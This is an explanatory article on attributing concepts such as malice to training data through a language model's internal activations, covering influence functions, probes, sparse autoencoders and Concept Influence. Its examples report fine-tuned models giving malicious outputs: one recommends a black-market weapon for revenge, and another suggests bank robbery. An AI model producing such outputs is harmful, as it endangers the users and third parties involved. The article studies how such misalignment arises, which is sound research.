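# Attributing Concepts to Training Data Through a Model's Internal Representations

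## What does it mean to attribute a concept, rather than a text, to training data?

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a chosen property of a trained model. For language models, that property has usually been the probability of a particular text, so researchers take something the model wrote and look for the training examples that made it more likely. Newer work replaces the text with a concept, such as malice or flattery, and measures the concept from the numbers the model computes internally as it processes an input.

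Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, describe a case where the difference matters. They fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available language model, on answers to politically sensitive survey questions. Half of the answers were ordinary, and half were slanted, with conspiracy theories and invented statistics. One slanted answer claims that leaked documents reveal a German plan to dominate Europe. When a prompt then asked how to get revenge on someone, the fine-tuned model recommended a black-market weapon and a recorded threat. Its answer also mentioned identity verification, a preference of "86% of users", privacy concerns and freedom-of-speech laws.

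The investigator wants to know which survey answers made the model malicious. Which answers raised the probability of this exact reply is a different question, because that probability depends on every word in the reply, including the remarks on privacy. Training examples that share only the reply's legal vocabulary can therefore rank high. Searching for similar texts doesn't help much either, because opinions about the European Union don't resemble advice on revenge.

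### The counterfactual and its estimate

Claiming that a training example contributed to something implies that the model would have been different with different training data. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) formalizes this in three steps. A list of weights $w$, one per training example, specifies the dataset, with a weight of 0 leaving an example out. A learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ turns those weights into trained parameters $\theta$. A measurement function $\varphi$ turns the parameters into a single number. Then $f(w) = \varphi(\mathcal{A}(w))$ gives that number as a function of the data, and attribution means predicting $f$ for other choices of $w$ without training a new model each time. In the paper's simplest example, the model is a linear regression and $\varphi$ is its squared error on one test point.

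Training is partly random, so the same data can produce different parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore distinguish how altered data would change the average model that a training recipe produces from how it would change one specific model, with its starting parameters and data order held fixed. An investigator who has a malicious model usually wants to know about that specific model.

Many attribution methods rest on the influence function, a tool from the robust statistics of the 1970s that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017. It gives a training example $z$ the score

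$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla_\theta \varphi(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \hat\theta).$$

On the right of the formula, $\mathcal{L}(z, \hat\theta)$ is the loss on $z$ at $\hat\theta$, the parameters at the end of training. For a language model, this loss is low when the model gives the text of $z$ a high probability. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ shows, for each parameter, how the loss on $z$ would change if that parameter rose slightly. Training moves the parameters against this gradient, hence the minus sign. On the left, $\nabla_\theta \varphi$ shows how the measured number $\varphi$ would change with each parameter. The superscript $\top$ makes the product a dot product, which sums over all parameters to give one score. If the score is positive, giving $z$ slightly more weight would raise $\varphi$.

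The matrix $H$ in the middle is the Hessian, which holds the second derivatives of the average training loss and so describes its curvature. Multiplying by the inverse of $H$ shrinks the push from $z$ in directions where the loss curves steeply and enlarges it where the loss is nearly flat. A large model's Hessian is far too big to compute with directly, so *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) approximates it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the approximation from two much smaller matrices.

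The formula follows from adding a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ to $z$ and letting training reach its new minimum. The gradient of the whole training objective is zero at a minimum, and for it to stay zero as $\varepsilon$ grows, the parameters must move at the rate $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \hat\theta)$. The chain rule converts this movement into a change in $\varphi$.

For example, fitting a single number to the data 2, 4 and 9 under half the squared error gives their mean, 5. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient of the loss on the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so the influence of the 9 on the parameter is +4. Removing one example out of $N$ corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/N$, so the predicted change is −4/3. Deleting the 9 and refitting lowers the mean to 3, a change of −2. The estimate has the right sign but is too small because it extrapolates in a straight line from an infinitesimal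 change. For a mean over a thousand numbers, it would be too small by only about a tenth of a percent.

Neural networks pose a worse problem, because the derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, and large networks satisfy neither condition. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the score as an approximation to the local effect of weighting $z$ more heavily while penalising any move away from the model's current parameters and outputs. They expect it to miss large reorganisations of the network during training, so an influence score can wrongly predict the effect of retraining.

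The derivation works for any $\varphi$ that is differentiable with respect to the model's parameters. Changing $\varphi$ changes only its gradient in the formula, not the Hessian or the training gradients. With an output target, $\varphi$ is the loss on a given text, such as the reply about revenge. A malice score from human graders or a second language model is harder to use as $\varphi$ because it depends on words the model has sampled, and we can't compute a gradient directly through the sampling. An internal target avoids this problem because $\varphi$ is computed from the model's activations.

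### Reading a concept from activations

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called its activation. This vector has 2,304 entries in the model that *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) examines. An activation depends on both the input and the model's parameters. Attribution is possible because the parameters are learned from the training data, so changing that data will generally change the activation even if the input stays the same.

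Researchers commonly reduce an activation's thousands of numbers to one by assuming that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The distance an activation extends along that direction then indicates how strongly the concept is present. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to find such a direction from a few examples. To define "striped" for an image classifier, a user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

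The pictures need not come from the network's own training data; some of the experiments used 30 images from a search engine. Because even an arbitrary handful of images yields a vector, Kim and colleagues trained each vector many times, typically 500, and rejected concepts whose measured effect was not consistent across the runs. They used the vectors to test whether the score for "zebra" rises when an activation moves towards "striped". This test examines a network after training and does not trace where its concept of stripes came from.

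Three kinds of concept reading are now common for language models. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for detecting and inducing concepts, gives formulas for all three. Here $h$ denotes the activation of one token.

A linear probe is a small classifier like those Kim and colleagues trained. It is trained on activations labeled positive where the concept is present and negative where it is absent. Training searches for a weight vector $w$ whose dot product with an activation $h$ gives the probe's reading, $h \cdot w$. The aim is for the readings to match the labels as closely as possible after a sigmoid function maps them to the range from 0 to 1.

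A steering vector can come from simple averaging. Take the mean activation over the positive examples and subtract the mean over the negative ones:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^{+}|}\sum_{h \in H^{+}} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^{-}|}\sum_{h \in H^{-}} h ,$$

where $H^{+}$ and $H^{-}$ are the two sets of activations (and have nothing to do with the Hessian). The name comes from what people do with the vector: while the model is generating text, they add a multiple of $w$ to its activations in order to push the output towards the concept. For attribution the same vector works in the other direction, as a measuring stick, and the reading is again $h \cdot w$.

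A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that re-expresses each activation in terms of a large number of features, only a few of them active at a time. It is trained to reconstruct the original activation from those few, without being given a concept to look for. The reading for one feature is $\sigma(h \cdot w_{\text{enc}} + b)$, where $w_{\text{enc}}$ and $b$ are that feature's learned weights and offset, and the function $\sigma$ in the version that Wu and colleagues use is zero until its input passes a threshold. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) uses 2.1 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4o. After training, people or another language model look at the texts that activate a feature most and write a description of it. A probe is instead trained to find a direction for a concept that somebody has already chosen. Because a sparse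 autoencoder's features are named only after they are learned, whether a label such as "malice" fits its feature has to be checked separately.

The categories overlap in practice. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* calls its directions probes but computes them as differences of means, from 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples per concept, citing a stronger causal connection to the model's outputs than logistic-regression probes have. To evaluate accuracy, it uses a second direction that corrects for variation in activations within each class. The same labelled examples therefore produce two directions for one concept. An investigator must choose which one to use in $\varphi$, and the choice can affect the ranking of the training data.

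Each of these formulas gives a score for each token. Taking the maximum or mean score over the tokens of a fixed set of query inputs gives a single number that depends on the model's parameters, that is, a measurement function. Kowal and colleagues use such functions in the influence formula in place of the loss on a text.

### Containing, activating and causing

Attributing a concept to training data means identifying which examples caused the model to have or use the concept. Once a concept reading exists, this is easy to confuse with identifying which examples contain the concept or which activate the reading.

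Whether a text contains malice is a fact about the text, so a person can settle it by reading, without the trained model. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, make a related distinction for factual answers. A source corroborates an answer if it supports what the answer states, and contributes to the answer if training on it influenced the model to produce that answer. Their running example is the diameter of the moon. An astronomy page that went online after training ended could corroborate the model's figure but could not have contributed to it.

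Conversely, data can cause a behaviour that they do not contain. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user then said they needed money fast and asked for ten ideas, the model's list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Searching the fine-tuning data for financial crime would miss the car advice that led to this answer. As Wang and colleagues point out, people would use different concepts to describe such training data and the resulting behaviour.

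To find the data that activate a reading, one runs every example through the trained network and sorts by score. This involves the model but not its training. Kim and colleagues scored pictures of stripes against a vector for the concept "CEO", and the three highest-ranking pictures showed pinstripes. The network evidently represents pinstripes and chief executives in similar ways, perhaps because of suits and ties. But those pictures would not necessarily have created the similarity even if they had been in the training set. The network might have learned it from thousands of office photographs, and would represent pinstripes in a new picture the same way. A text can also produce high activation but have very little influence. If a language model already gives the text a probability close to one, the loss gradient on it is small, and training on it again hardly changes the parameters.

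In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) asked the causal question of which training examples were important for learning a concept in a model's hidden layer. Because a probe's accuracy measures how well the network has learned the concept, they replaced this with the more convenient question of which training examples mattered most for the probe's predictions on test images. The replacement is reasonable, but it attributes the combined behaviour of the network and the probe, which represents the concept only as well as the probe does.

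Their setup also keeps apart two datasets that are easy to mix up, the one that trained the network and the labelled one that trained the probe. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) attributes to the second kind. It breaks a probe's score on a test image into a sum with one term per labelled example,

$$\tau_i(x) = \lambda_i\, x_i^{\top} x ,$$

where $x$ is the activation of the test image, $x_i$ that of labelled example $i$, and $\lambda_i$ the coefficient of that example in the probe. The result identifies the individual animals that account for most of the probe's direction. This is useful for checking the measuring instrument, and it leaves open which training images led the network to represent the concept in the first place.

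The phrase "have or use" is also ambiguous, because a model may acquire a concept at one stage of training and come to use it more readily at another. Wang and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's pretraining data (the large body of text a model learns from before any fine-tuning) because they hypothesised that the representations important for generalisation form at that stage. If the same holds for Qwen2.5-7B, the model could have represented malice long before it was fine-tuned on the slanted survey answers, and fine-tuning changed how readily it used that representation. An influence ranking over the survey answers can then explain why the model used the concept in its reply about revenge, but it does not cover the pretraining texts from which the model acquired the concept.

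## How is an internal concept reading turned into an attribution score?

Kowal and colleagues call their method Concept Influence. For the model fine-tuned on slanted survey answers, the method scores each training answer by how much it raised the malice reading on a reply such as the one about revenge.

The calculation needs a layer $\ell$, a direction $v$ in that layer's activation space, and a query input $x_q$, which here is the prompt together with the reply. Running the model on $x_q$ up to layer $\ell$ produces the activation $a_\ell(x_q; \theta)$, and the measurement function is

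$$\varphi(\theta) = v \cdot a_\ell(x_q; \theta).$$

The direction $v$ stays fixed as $\theta$ changes, even though a model trained on different data would also supply different activations for computing $v$.

The next step is to find the gradient of $\varphi$ with respect to the parameters. Because $\varphi$ is a dot product with $v$, its gradient with respect to the activation is simply $v$, whatever the query. A table called the Jacobian, $J_q$, connects the activation to the parameters. It has a row for each entry of the activation and a column for each parameter, and each cell holds the rate at which that entry changes with that parameter. The chain rule then gives

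$$\nabla_\theta \varphi = J_q^{\top} v.$$

This table would be enormous for a model with billions of parameters, but backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, finds the product without building the table. It starts from $v$ at layer $\ell$, instead of from the loss at the output as in training, and works back towards the input. As Kowal and colleagues point out, the query enters only through $J_q$. The reply's wording therefore doesn't affect which change in the activation matters, but it still affects which parameters would produce that change.

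The last step multiplies by the inverse curvature and by the gradient of each training example's loss:

$$s(z) = -\,(J_q^{\top} v)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \hat\theta).$$

To reduce computation, Grosse and colleagues first multiply the query's gradient by the inverse curvature, $H^{-1}$, and then take the dot product of the result with each training gradient, so they multiply by $H^{-1}$ once per query instead of once per training example. Every training example still needs a backward pass, as it does with an output target. On 1,000 examples, Kowal and colleagues measured 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence and 1,161 for ordinary influence functions, excluding the time to estimate the curvature. They also derive much faster scores by dropping the curvature and the Jacobians.

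### The sign

A positive $s(z)$ still means that more weight on $z$ would raise the reading. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) follows the same convention for fine-tuning data. Kowal and colleagues include the minus sign in their general influence formula but omit it from their equation for Concept Influence (which also has $f$ where the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ should be). Taken literally, that equation would give the lowest scores to the survey answers that raised the malice reading most.

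A formula without the minus sign can be correct if it predicts the effect of removing an example. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) derives such a formula. But Kowal and colleagues treat high scores as a sign that an example promotes the trait, and the trait weakens when they remove the highest-scoring examples and retrain. This fits the formula with the minus sign, so the omission is probably a notation error.

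It is easy to drop the score's minus sign by mistake when switching $\varphi$ from a loss to a concept reading. If $\varphi$ is the loss on a text, a training example that made the text more likely lowered $\varphi$ and gets a negative score, so dropping the minus sign usefully moves it to the top of the ranking. If $\varphi$ is a concept reading, the responsible examples raised $\varphi$, and dropping the minus sign moves them to the bottom. Grosse and colleagues avoid the problem for output targets by setting $\varphi$ to the log-probability of the reply, which rises when the loss falls.

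### A model small enough to check by hand

Let a single layer have activation $a = Wx$, where the input $x$ has two entries and $W$ is a 2-by-2 matrix of parameters. Let $v = (1, 0)$, so the concept reading is the first entry of $a$, and let the query input be $x_q = (1, 0)$. For each training example, let $g$ be the gradient of its loss with respect to $a$.

The gradient of that loss with respect to $W$ is the matrix $g x^{\top}$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $g_i x_j$. In the same way, the gradient of the concept reading is $v x_q^{\top}$. If we set $H$ to the identity matrix, which amounts to ignoring curvature, the score is minus the sum of the entrywise products of these two matrices. That sum factorises:

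$$s = -(v \cdot g)(x_q \cdot x).$$

Training item A has $x = (1, 0)$ and $g = (-0.5, 0)$, so it scores $-(-0.5)(1) = 0.5$. Item C has the same input but $g = (0, -3)$. Its gradient is six times as large, yet it scores 0 because $v \cdot g = 0$.

One training step confirms both numbers. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on A adds 0.05 to the top-left entry of $W$, and the query's concept reading rises by 0.05, which is the learning rate times the score. Training on C adds 0.3 to the entry below. This moves the query's activation six times as far as with A, but at right angles to $v$, so the reading does not change.

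The second factor, $x_q \cdot x$, depends on how similar the inputs are. An example with A's gradient but the input $(0, 1)$ would score 0, because it changes only the second column of $W$, which the query doesn't use. In a language model, $x$ corresponds to the activation entering a layer. A survey answer that pushes strongly towards malice can still score low if its activations entering the layer are very different from those of the reply about revenge.

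An output target would rank the two items differently. Suppose the log-probability of the query's reply has the gradient $(0.2, 1)$ at the activation, because most of the reply's wording depends on the second entry. Then A scores 0.1 and C scores 3. Item C resembles a survey answer that shares the reply's legal vocabulary, so training on it makes the reply much more likely without changing the concept reading.

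However, C's score of exactly 0 depends on setting $H$ to the identity. In the Kronecker-factored approximation that underlies EK-FAC, one of a layer's two smaller matrices, $\Sigma_x$, records how the entries of the layer's inputs vary together, and the other, $\Sigma_g$, does the same for the gradients at its output. The score becomes

$$s = -(v^{\top} \Sigma_g^{-1} g)(x_q^{\top} \Sigma_x^{-1} x).$$

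Let $\Sigma_x$ be the identity and let $\Sigma_g$ have ones on the diagonal and 0.5 off it. Item A now scores about 0.67 and item C scores −2. The off-diagonal 0.5 couples the two entries of the activation, so when C raises the second entry, the rest of the training data lower the first to compensate. C now has a stronger influence than A, in the negative direction, even though it never pushes the activation along the concept direction.

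So the ranking can depend heavily on $H$, which is also the hardest part to estimate. Kowal and colleagues estimate it with EK-FAC, fit on 5,000 training examples by default. Before inverting the estimate, they add 0.001 to every curvature value. This step, called damping, prevents nearly flat directions from dominating. For a direction with curvature 0.00001, it reduces the magnification from 100,000 times to about 990.

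Damping can make influence estimates worse because it most strongly suppresses low-curvature directions, which Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found are essential for good estimates. They also compared predicted scores with the results of actual retraining and found only modest correlations for EK-FAC. Using EK-FAC as the starting point for an iterative calculation improved the correlations. On a convolutional network, a type used mainly for images, the rank correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.6 when they also averaged over several trained models. A poor ranking from an internal target therefore does not necessarily mean that the concept direction is wrong.

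### Choosing the query inputs

Kowal and colleagues take their query inputs from the fine-tuned model. The model answers a set of evaluation prompts, and a second language model scores each response for the trait from 0 to 100. They then average the gradients of the few highest-scoring responses. Because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, this is the same as using the mean concept reading over those responses as $\varphi$. Only the averaged gradient has to be stored, however many responses went into it. Using only the top response or the top five made little difference in their experiments.

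Ordinary influence functions use the same responses, which makes the comparison between the two targets fairer. Sampling from the fine-tuned model also ensures that the queries show the behaviour the investigator wants explained. A malicious reply written by someone else might produce activations that rarely occur when the model writes its own replies.

The drawback is that $\varphi$ keeps the text fixed. Concept Influence predicts how strongly a model trained without a particular survey answer would represent malice when given the old reply about the black-market weapon. It doesn't predict what that model would write in response to the revenge prompt, which might be a suggestion to have a conversation or spend some time apart. The two can differ because a model that would never write the old reply can still represent it as malicious. The original Qwen2.5-7B might well have a high malice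 reading on that text before any fine-tuning.

An investigator could instead take the reading at the last token of the prompt, before the reply begins. A high reading there can't come from malicious words in the reply, but it might come from the word "revenge" in the prompt, and the representation may still be too weak to measure well. Either way, the score is about an activation on a given input. Retraining is needed to find out whether a change in that activation also changes what the model writes.

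Choosing the highest-scoring responses also narrows what the ranking explains. If the fine-tuned model usually gives mildly unpleasant answers and only occasionally recommends weapons, the top five will be about weapons, and the training examples that cause the usual unpleasantness may rank low. The judge's errors also affect the ranking. If it scores a dark joke as malicious, the joke can become one of the five texts whose gradients produce the ranking.

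### Which number to differentiate

The projection $v \cdot a$ is one way to turn an activation into a concept reading. Kowal and colleagues also use features from sparse autoencoders and from crosscoders, which are related dictionaries that can cover several layers or models at once. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) applies the same influence formula to attention heads. The attribution score depends on the reading's gradient, which can differ greatly between two readings even when both identify the same texts as containing a concept.

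If the reading is, for example, the probability $p$ from a probe's sigmoid, its gradient with respect to the activation is $p(1-p)\,w$. The factor in front of $w$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. This factor doesn't change the ranking for a single query, because it scales every training example's score equally. But in an average over several queries, one with $p = 0.99$ gets about 1/25 of the weight of one with $p = 0.5$. If the queries are the most malicious replies the model produced, a malice probe will probably give most of them a $p$ close to 1, so the few with $p$ nearer 0.5 would dominate the ranking.

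Leaving out the sigmoid fixes this problem. Its input is the log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, whose gradient is $w$ at every level of confidence. This matches practice for output targets, where Wang, Nguyen and colleagues give the correct-class margin (how far a classifier's score for the right class exceeds its scores for the others) as an example of a measurement function. With two classes, that margin is the log-odds of the right answer.

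Konz and colleagues attribute a probe's predictions using TRAK, which needs a label for every image, so they had one of their trained probes label the images as containing the concept or not. They averaged the scores over the whole validation set, including images without the concept, which makes the result harder to interpret as a cause of the concept. A training image can gain importance by helping the network represent snakes, but also by helping it tell that a photograph of a teapot contains no snake. Using $v \cdot a$ on snake pictures alone would count only help in representing snakes.

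Sparse autoencoder features have the opposite problem from saturation. While a feature is below its threshold, a small change in the model's parameters leaves the feature's activation at zero, so the gradient is zero and every training example scores 0. This can easily happen when an investigator applies a feature to a model that does not yet show the behaviour, for instance before fine-tuning. The problem is less visible in an average over many tokens, because tokens where the feature is inactive contribute nothing and the remaining ones determine the ranking.

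Using the pre-activation $h \cdot w_{\text{enc}} + b$, the value before the threshold is applied, restores a gradient, but the score then measures changes in the pre-activation rather than in the feature's activation. A training example that raises the pre-activation from −10 to −9 gets a positive score, even though the feature stays off and the autoencoder's reconstruction doesn't change. The substitution is reasonable for a feature just below its threshold, but if the feature is far below it, the resulting ranking may have little to do with whether the feature ever becomes active.

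A feature also has two directions. The encoder direction $w_{\text{enc}}$ determines how strongly the feature responds to an activation, and the decoder direction is what the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active. One reason to use the decoder direction as $v$ is that it shows what the feature contributes to the activation, but a drawback is that the decoder directions of different features can overlap.

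Suppose one feature has the decoder direction $(1, 0)$ and another has $(0.6, 0.8)$. If only the second is active, with strength 1, the activation is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and projecting it onto the first feature's decoder direction gives 0.6 even though the first feature is inactive. An encoder direction of $(1, -0.75)$ for the first feature gives the correct reading of 0. In the small model with $H$ as the identity, switching $v$ from the first feature's decoder direction to its encoder direction leaves item A's score at 0.5 but changes item C's from 0 to −2.25, although both directions carry the same label.

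Chen and colleagues also list the autoencoder's accuracy in reconstructing activations as a possible target for such features. Reconstruction can improve without the concept becoming any stronger, so the feature's activation is a better target for an investigator looking for the source of malice.

Finally, a projection grows with the length of the activation. If $v = (1, 0)$ and the activation goes from $(3, 4)$ to $(6, 8)$, the reading doubles from 3 to 6 although the activation's direction hasn't changed. A training example that makes activations longer in general would therefore get a positive score for malice, and for any other concept whose reading is positive on the query. This could matter because the layers of most language models rescale an activation to a standard length before using it, which removes much of the effect of a uniform increase.

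Dividing the projection by the activation's length gives the cosine of the angle between $v$ and the activation, which is 0.6 in both cases. This removes the effect of uniform growth but makes the reading sensitive to everything else in the activation. Item C, which raises only the second entry, would lower the reading because it turns the activation away from $v$. Whether this is right depends on the concept. For example, a reply can become more technical without becoming less malicious, but the added technical content may lower the cosine for malice. The projection seems the better default, and the cosine can be used to check whether the top-ranked examples score highly only because they lengthen activations.

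### Layers above the reading get no credit

The concept reading at layer $\ell$ does not depend on any parameter in the layers above, so the entries for those parameters in $\nabla_\theta \varphi$ are exactly zero. EK-FAC treats each layer separately, as Grosse and colleagues show, so the attribution score is a sum with one term per layer, and the terms for all layers above $\ell$ are zero for every training example. An exact inverse Hessian could still give those layers some indirect weight by linking their parameters to the lower ones, as the off-diagonal 0.5 linked the two entries in the small model.

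Kowal and colleagues take their readings at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 of Llama3.1-8B. An internal target can detect data that make the model represent a concept more strongly by layer $\ell$, where the reading is taken, but not data that only change how later layers use it. Suppose that some survey answers changed only the layers above 20 of the Qwen model, so that a representation of malice that used to lead to a refusal now led to advice on weapons. Each of those answers would score 0 and look harmless in the ranking, even though they had drastically changed the model's behaviour.

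*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) addresses a similar gap between representation and use in steering. It examines what happens inside a model when researchers inject a concept vector into its activations. A feature may respond strongly to the vector but have little effect on the next word, because later layers can filter out its contribution. The paper therefore multiplies the feature's sensitivity to the injected vector by the prediction's sensitivity to the feature. A feature gets a high score only if both are large. Concept Influence has no equivalent of the second factor, so it can rank an example highly for strengthening a representation that has little effect on the model's output.

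Reading the concept at a higher layer would include more parameters, but it may also change the kind of training data that ranks highly. Grosse and colleagues found that, for output targets, influence is spread roughly evenly across layers on average. Influence in the lowest and highest layers is tied more to specific tokens, while influence in the middle layers reflects more abstract similarities. Excluding the upper layers may therefore leave out both some vocabulary matching and real changes in how the model uses a concept.

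This complicates any comparison between an internal target and an output target. If Concept Influence ranks legal vocabulary lower, the reason may be the concept direction or the missing layers. Scoring the output target with only the parameters up to layer $\ell$ would help separate the two explanations, since both methods would then use the same part of the model.

Konz and colleagues attributed the concept "snake" in an image classifier and found that the top-ranked training images depended on which layer they probed. For an early layer, the images showed textures resembling snakeskin, while for deeper layers they showed whole snakes. Restricting the probe to a few entries of the activation shifted the ranking towards honeycomb-like patterns. All these probes carried the label "snake", but an investigator who looked only at the early layer might have concluded that the network learned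 about snakes from pictures of textures.

Even below layer $\ell$, researchers rarely include every parameter. Grosse and colleagues use only the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of a language model that process each token separately, and treat the attention parameters as fixed. Kowal and colleagues instead use only the self-attention parameters, through which tokens exchange information, because these gave similar performance with much less memory. Scores from only every fifth or sixth layer correlated above 0.9 with scores from all layers in almost every setting, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for the datasets of medical advice and mathematical mistakes. They therefore use the self-attention parameters of every layer in their reported results, unless they state otherwise. These correlations don't show whether the scores would also be similar if they used perceptron parameters instead of attention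 parameters.

### Tokens

Each token in a reply has its own activation and reading. The mean reading weights them equally, so if ten tokens out of two hundred describe the weapon, they carry a twentieth of the weight. The Jacobians of the other tokens, including those on privacy and freedom of speech, also contribute to the score. A survey answer that produces similar internal inputs at those tokens can score highly, but only if training on it also moves the activations along $v$, towards malice. The score can therefore still depend partly on wording, which the internal target was supposed to prevent.

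Taking the maximum reading over the tokens avoids this dilution, but the gradient then comes entirely from the token with the highest reading. That token may be the word "lethality" in the revenge reply, or a punctuation mark where the model collects information about the sentence. A slight change in the parameters can also give a different token the highest reading, which may change the ranking abruptly.

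A training example's length can also affect its score. Grosse and colleagues sum the loss over an example's tokens instead of averaging it, so a long document can have a larger gradient than a short one simply because it has more tokens. For pairs of instructions and responses, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* notes that the standard loss covers only the response. A survey question still shapes the activations from which the model predicts the answer, but the model isn't trained to predict the question. A malicious phrase that appears only in the question therefore affects the score indirectly, through the gradients of the answer.

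## Can comparing activations replace computing gradients?

Concept Influence needs a backward pass through the model for every training example. Kowal and colleagues also derive two scores that don't need one. Projection difference is the concept reading of a training answer minus the reading of the model's own answer to the same prompt. The vector filter uses only the reading of the training answer. Deriving these scores takes four steps, each of which discards something that can change the ranking.

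### From the influence formula to a single dot product

The first step sets the Hessian $H$ to the identity matrix. The score then predicts the effect of one plain gradient step on $z$ instead of the effect of weighting $z$ more heavily and training to a new minimum. This leaves out the opposing effect of the other training data, like the one seen when item C's score fell to −2. Kowal and colleagues describe earlier results with this shortcut as mixed.

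For the second step, we split the training gradient in the same way as the query's. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on $z$ with respect to its activation at layer $\ell$, and let $J_z$ be the Jacobian that connects this activation to the parameters. For the parameters up to layer $\ell$, the only ones that affect the concept reading, the training gradient is $J_z^{\top} g$, so

$$s(z) = -\,v^{\top} J_q J_z^{\top} g = -\,v^{\top} M g, \qquad M = J_q J_z^{\top}.$$

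The loss on $z$ would fall fastest if its activation moved along $-g$. Training can move the activation only by changing parameters, and the query uses the same parameters. The matrix $M$ converts the push at the training example into the resulting movement of the query's activation. Setting $M$ to the identity leaves

$$s(z) = -\,v \cdot g.$$

This score no longer depends on the query, which entered the formula only through $J_q$. Each training answer's score is therefore the same whether the investigator asks about the reply on revenge or any other reply.

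In the single-layer model from the previous section, $M$ is the identity multiplied by $x_q \cdot x$, the similarity of the two inputs. A third training item, B, with input $(0, 1)$ and gradient $(-2, 0)$, shows what happens without that factor.

| Training item | Input $x$ | Loss gradient $g$ | Score with the true $M$ | Score with $M = I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
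| B | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| C | (1, 0) | (0, −3) | 0 | 0 |

B's true score is 0 because training on it changes only the column of $W$ that the query doesn't use, but B ranks first with $M = I$. In a real dataset, a villain's speech from a novel might behave like B. Training on it could push the model strongly towards malice, but mostly through parameters that matter little when the model gives advice.

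*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) shows that the dot product of two inputs' gradients factorises in the same way for the weights of any one layer.

The identity can also hide a real influence. Add a second layer to the toy model, so that $a = W_2 W_1 x$, and let both layers learn. Let $W_1$ be the identity and

$$W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

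for a training example with the same input as the query. Item A now scores 1.5 and item C scores 3. A training step on C raises the second entry of the first layer's output by 0.3, and $W_2$ adds that entry to the concept reading, which therefore rises by 0.3 as well. With $M = I$, C would still score 0.

The off-diagonal entries of $M$ may matter most in the cases that make attribution interesting, where training on one thing changes another. For example, fine-tuning on wrong answers to arithmetic problems can make a model more malicious, even though those answers don't obviously push an activation towards malice. Kowal and colleagues found activation-based scores less reliable than gradients on such data.

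The harm done by the second step depends on how much $M$ varies between training examples. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) interprets a matrix of this kind as a model-specific measure of how similar two inputs are. The larger this measure is, the more learning from one input is likely to change the model's prediction on the other. The second step does not change a ranking if $M$ is the same positive multiple of the identity for every training example.

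*COLD-Steer* (2026) argues for a related simplification, which treats the dot product of any two examples' gradients as 1. This works if the gradients nearly all share one direction, which the paper predicts when a model encodes a concept linearly and consistently across inputs. The assumption seems safer for a thousand survey answers in the same format than for a dataset that mixes surveys with code and recipes.

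### Replacing the gradient with a difference

Computing $-v \cdot g$ still takes a backward pass from the loss down to layer $\ell$. The third step removes it. Let $x$ now be the prompt of a training example, $y$ the answer in the training data and $y'$ the answer that the model itself gives. Projection difference is

$$s_{\text{PD}}(z) = v \cdot \left[a_\ell(x, y) - a_\ell(x, y')\right],$$

where each activation is a mean over the tokens of the answer. The idea is that training moves the model away from $y'$ and towards $y$, so the push $-g$ should point roughly from one activation to the other.

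This step is a heuristic substitution, not a Taylor expansion, although Kowal and colleagues call the resulting scores first-order approximations. A Taylor expansion describes how a function changes near a point, with an error that shrinks as the change gets smaller. The gradient $g$ describes how the loss would respond to a small change in one text's activations. Projection difference instead compares the activations of two texts, which may be far apart, and the derivation doesn't bound the error.

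The substitution would be exact if training minimised half the squared distance between the model's current activation $a'$ and a target activation $a$. The gradient at $a'$ would then be $a' - a$, and the push would be $a - a'$. But language models learn to predict the next token, and the gradient of their loss has this "prediction minus target" form only at the output, where it equals the predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the correct token. The layers above $\ell$ then convert this gradient into $g$, and they can rotate it or cancel parts of it.

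Kowal and colleagues' equation for the substitution also has a sign error. It sets the loss gradient proportional to the training answer's activation minus that of the model's answer, but the loss gradient points away from the training answer. Their formula for Concept Influence is missing a minus sign, so the two errors cancel and projection difference has the right sign.

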